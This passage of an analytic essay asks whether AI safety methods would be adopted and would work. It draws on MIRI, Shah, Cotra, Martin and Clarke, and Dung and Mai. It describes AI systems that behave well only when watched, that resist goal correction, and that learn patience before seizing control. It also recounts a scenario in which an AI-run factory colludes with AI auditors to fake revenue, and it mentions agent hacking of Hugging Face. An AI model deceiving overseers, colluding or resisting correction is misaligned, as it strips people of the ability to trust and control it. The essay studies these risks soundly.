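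The drawback is that the model can't learn from good ideas the overseer doesn't recognise. If people had judged every move of a Go program this way, it might never have played much better than they did. Shah guesses that the method would improve today's models because the feedback is more precise, though it would take more human effort. The method could therefore limit performance little now, but much more once models have much better ideas than their overseers.

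Being unable to show that a method works is a different problem. Suppose one in ten proposed methods works, and a test passes all of those but also half of the useless ones, because some misaligned systems behave well when people are watching. Out of 100 methods, 10 good ones and 45 useless ones pass, so a method that passes has an 18% chance of working. Even if every developer adopted it, the danger would still be very high. A better test that passed only one in twenty of the useless methods would raise the chance that a passing method works from 18% to 69%.

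### The view that no adequate method exists

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the last row of the table describes our situation. The central claim of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as quoted in a Lawfare review, is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

*The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that training changes how a system behaves, but developers have no way to give it a particular goal or to check which goal it has. The system will probably end up with goals that were only correlated with good scores in training. Similarly, people evolved to like sweet and fatty foods because these were once a good guide to nutrition, and they now invent junk food. A capable system with the wrong goal would also resist correction, because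 changing its goal would stop it from pursuing the one it has.

Engineers normally deal with such problems by failing, learning and trying again. MIRI objects that some appear only once a system is powerful enough to win against humanity, so developers have to solve them on the "first critical try". Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* adds that even a well-funded crash programme could not correctly identify an adequate solution. On that view, a good method already in the literature would help little, because developers could not tell that it was adequate.

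If this is right, the catastrophe could happen even if every developer adopted feedback training, classifiers and the other methods. Adoption would still matter, because every developer would have to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and let people keep using today's safe applications. Getting every developer to stop is a weakest-link problem with a very heavy alignment tax, since each would have to give up the most valuable product it might ever make.

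MIRI argues persuasively that nobody can verify a system's goals and that some mistakes would allow no second attempt. Its case is less persuasive when it moves from "this could easily go wrong" to "this almost certainly will". Shah told 80,000 Hours that he accepts Yudkowsky's argument as a reason to think misaligned goals are plausible, but doesn't see how it makes them extremely likely. Developers will probably train models on tasks that last a week or a month at most, so any cheating a model learns should take place within that time. Taking over the world makes sense only for goals that extend much further into the future. Shah grants that short-term cheating might generalise into long-term ambition, but he doesn't think it is the default.

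Shah also takes little comfort from how well current models behave, because he was originally worried about AI whose work people can't follow, and today's systems mostly aren't like that. So he and MIRI disagree less about the present evidence than their conclusions suggest.

### Whether self-interest would be enough

Shah had been more optimistic about developers in 2019, when he was a PhD student at Berkeley. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he guessed there was a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even if the specialised field of AI safety vanished. He believed this mainly because he expected a gradual takeoff. He thought AI systems would fail in small ways before they failed in fatal ones, and that researchers would fix the underlying problem instead of patching the symptom and redeploying. If AI went from below human level to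 vastly beyond it within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70%.

Shah also thought developers would be careful out of self-interest, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everybody else. A government can threaten a rival with nuclear weapons and hope never to suffer the damage itself, but with misaligned AI, he said, "that affects you too".

A good objection to the argument about adoption is that developers, unlike most polluters, could not escape the harm if their systems caused human extinction. If a developer knew that its next system would kill everyone and that a method would prevent this, it would use the method even if no law required it, whatever its rivals did.

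Developers won't know that, though, so they will have to compare a definite cost with an uncertain danger. Suppose a method costs a company $1 billion and a catastrophe would destroy everything the company has, which is worth $100 billion. On purely selfish grounds, the company should adopt the method if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. If the catastrophe would also cost the rest of the world $100 trillion, the method is worth using if it lowers the chance by more than about a thousandth of a percentage point. If the reduction falls between those figures, a selfish, rational company will refuse a method that is worth using for the world as a whole. Executives value their own lives as well as their shares, which narrows the gap, but the company still can't lose more than it has, however much other people lose.

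Disagreement about the danger makes this worse. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and thinks the method would halve it, expects a reduction of five percentage points and adopts the method, while one who puts the chance at 1% expects a reduction of half a point and doesn't, though both may be sincere. If each of six developers independently has an 80% chance of being worried enough to adopt it, the chance that all six are is 26%. Shah says that by far the biggest obstacle to a worldwide pause is that people don't agree that AI would take over.

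Developers acting out of self-interest may also leave the most important dangers unaddressed. Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a company that trains a very capable model on human feedback and takes only the obvious precautions. These would fix problems that make the model hard to sell, such as making prejudiced remarks or deleting customers' code, but would not remove the risk of an AI takeover. The company would then have a popular product that seemed safe, and no commercial reason to take further precautions. Cotra chose these assumptions as a starting point for analysis, not as a forecast, and many developers now do more than the company she describes.

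Other industries give some idea of how well fear of disaster makes companies careful. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of Boeing. Two crashes of the 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, after managers had played down known flaws in the flight control system. Boeing paid heavily and is still one of the giants of its industry. The comparison isn't perfect, because Boeing's managers had no reason to think that they would die in the crashes, but they had other strong reasons to avoid crashes, and those weren't enough to prevent them.

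Even a company that wants to be careful may adopt safety methods slowly. Shah says that a change meant to make a model safer can interfere with any of perhaps a hundred other requirements, such as its speed or its ability in other languages. A company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time. He advises outsiders to treat AI companies as apathetic, although he thinks they do care.

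He is also more worried about governance than about technical research. If AI starts doing AI research, it should speed up alignment research about as much as capabilities research, because the two are so similar. Governing AI takes different skills, and officials may be unwilling to hand much of that work to AI. Someone can therefore be optimistic about finding safety methods and still expect trouble getting them used.

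### How far misbehaviour can be patched

Shah's optimism in 2019 depended on researchers fixing the causes of misbehaviour and not only its symptoms. Martin and Clarke, who compared the takeover scenarios, ask a related question about how far developers can get by correcting each problem as it appears. They call this the hackability of alignment. Hackability may decide the outcome of a slow takeoff, but it hardly matters in a fast one because nobody has time to correct anything.

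If patches always work, developers can keep correcting their systems until the systems are safe. If patches never work, accidents keep happening, and people will hopefully slow down until somebody finds a better method. Martin and Clarke think the greatest danger lies in between, where patches work until systems become too capable for them.

In one scenario, an AI-run factory colludes with AI auditors to report revenue it never earned. Suppose the owner adds another auditor and the accounts become accurate. The owner now trusts the system more and lets it run ten factories. The same thing happens after each later problem, until the systems can fool any auditor the owner can buy. By then they run most of the company. Each repair is sensible, but together the repairs lead people to give the systems control they would never have given to a system that kept failing.

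Martin and Clarke see a strong case that we are heading for this middle situation, at least without new techniques. The best methods they knew of train AI to produce results that look good to people, which goes wrong only when people can no longer tell whether the results are good. Cotra adds that fixing such failures may make later problems harder to see. If developers penalise a system for trying to seize control, it may learn to be more patient rather than not to try.

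Self-interest gives little protection here. Developers would fix every fault they could see, much as Shah expected, and their record would look excellent. It would look just as good if patches were going to work forever, so we can't tell from a long run of successful repairs whether they will.

### Whether accidents would change developers' behaviour

The hopeful part of this argument is that systems nobody can patch would frighten people into slowing down. Martin and Clarke's comparisons with nuclear weapons, which countries held back from using, and fossil fuels, which they kept burning, help test that idea.

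AI would resemble nuclear weapons only if a smaller version of the disaster had already happened, as at Hiroshima, the harm quickly followed the decision that caused it, and people were sure beforehand that deployment would be catastrophic. A sudden attack by a misaligned system would be closer to the nuclear case. The gradual loss of control in Christiano's and Critch's stories is much closer to the climate case, because the profits come long before the damage and people may never see a single event they can call the disaster.

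The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, is a small real-world test. The harm was quick, and nobody could dispute that it had happened. Within five months, companies had called for a slower pace and signed an accord on safety controls, and Anthropic had delayed a training run, though other events contributed to all of these steps. But no leading developer stopped deploying its agents, and Congress passed no law. The response was stronger than the climate comparison would suggest but far weaker than the nuclear one would.

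People may also disagree about what an accident means. A reader of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quoted the writer Gwern's remark about the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, that one man's warning shot is another's "easily patched minor bug". Yudkowsky and Soares expect such disagreement to persist. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reason that a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes, so any disaster that people survive will probably come from a much weaker system. Developers could then truthfully say that their newest model is nothing like the one that failed. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* finds it quite plausible that none of the accidents it considers, including AI-caused pandemics, military accidents and attacks on infrastructure, would lead to an adequate response.

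Advances in capability, rather than accidents, may be what changes developers' minds. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk and ask what had altered their views. Shah recalls that, with about one exception, they named an improvement in capability, such as the release of GPT-4. If that is typical, developers could become more worried without a disaster, though a more capable model also gives them a reason to race.

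### Methods that fail together

Developers can combine several safety methods so that if one fails, another may still work, which engineers call defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (October 2025), Dung and Mai asked how much protection this gives. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, their failures are independent, and any one method is enough, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, the chance stays at 10%.

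A mixture of the two is more realistic. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI systems learn to deceive people early in training, and that this deception defeats all ten methods. Then the risk can't fall below 5%, and an eleventh method with the same weakness wouldn't change that.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them:

- Developers won't accept the alignment tax.
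- Capability grows too far or too suddenly.
- Systems become deceptive early in training.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging a piece of work is no easier than doing it.
- Lessons from alignment training carry over badly to new situations.

The table counts how many of these affect each method, according to their summary.

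| Method | How it works | Conditions that defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates them, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | 5, perhaps 6 |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal activity linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
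| Scientist AI | The system explains the world and has no goals in it | 1, perhaps 3 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | People divide hard tasks among AI helpers, then train a new model on the results | 2 |

The two feedback methods and weak-to-strong generalisation require few extra resources, but they all fail under the same five conditions. All three are variations on one process, in which developers pretrain a model and then correct it using judgements of its work. Combining them therefore adds much less safety than one would expect from three separate methods.

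Scientist AI, a design that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, would have one part that develops theories that might explain what it observes and another that uses them to answer questions and state how uncertain the answers are. The system would never plan or act to pursue a goal, so it should have no reason to deceive anyone. It could help with research or check the actions of more conventional AI. But goals might still emerge in a sufficiently capable system, and even one without goals could give dangerous help to people who ask for it. Dung and Mai also expect Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

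In iterated distillation and amplification, a person splits a problem that is too hard for one mind into easier parts. To judge a plan for a new power station, for instance, one AI helper might estimate demand while others check the costs and the safety record. The person and the helpers together can do more than the person alone, which is the amplification. Developers then train a new model to do the group's work alone, which is the distillation, and use copies of it as the next set of helpers. In principle, the skills that build up all come from human supervision, but having people divide up every task is very expensive, and at some point the tasks may become too complicated for people to divide. Dung and Mai count this method as safe from deception and collusion in their summary, but they say in their discussion that helpers working on different parts might deceive and collude, so the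 figure of 2 may be too low.

These counts are Dung and Mai's judgements, from an analysis they call exploratory. One likely condition can also matter more than five unlikely ones. Representation engineering complicates the pattern too, because it has a fairly low alignment tax and few weaknesses. Dung and Mai think that representation engineering and debate could make up for most of each other's weaknesses, although both depend on alignment training carrying over well to new situations. They know of no highly capable general system that uses debate.

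The main weakness of Scientist AI, and one of the two main weaknesses of iterated amplification, is that developers may refuse to accept the alignment tax. If these methods work, the outcome depends on whether developers adopt them. For methods with a low tax, universal adoption could leave every developer exposed to the same flaw. For example, if every developer used human feedback, early deception could defeat it in all their systems at once.

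Having each developer use a different method is better if aligned systems can hold the others in check, but worse if one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe. If six developers all use the same method with an 18% chance of working, there is an 18% chance that every system is safe and an 82% chance that none is. If they use six different methods, each with an 18% chance of working and independent flaws, there is a 70% chance that at least one developer's systems are safe, but almost no chance that all six developers' are.

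If every developer could use all six methods on every system, and any one of them were enough, there would be a 70% chance that everyone was safe. This would combine variety with universal adoption, but each developer would bear six taxes instead of one. Some of the methods may also be incompatible, since Scientist AI needs a new kind of system and iterated amplification needs a new way of training one. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will pay for these two methods while they fear falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects develop them instead. Such a project could establish whether the methods work, but companies would still have to be persuaded or required to use them.
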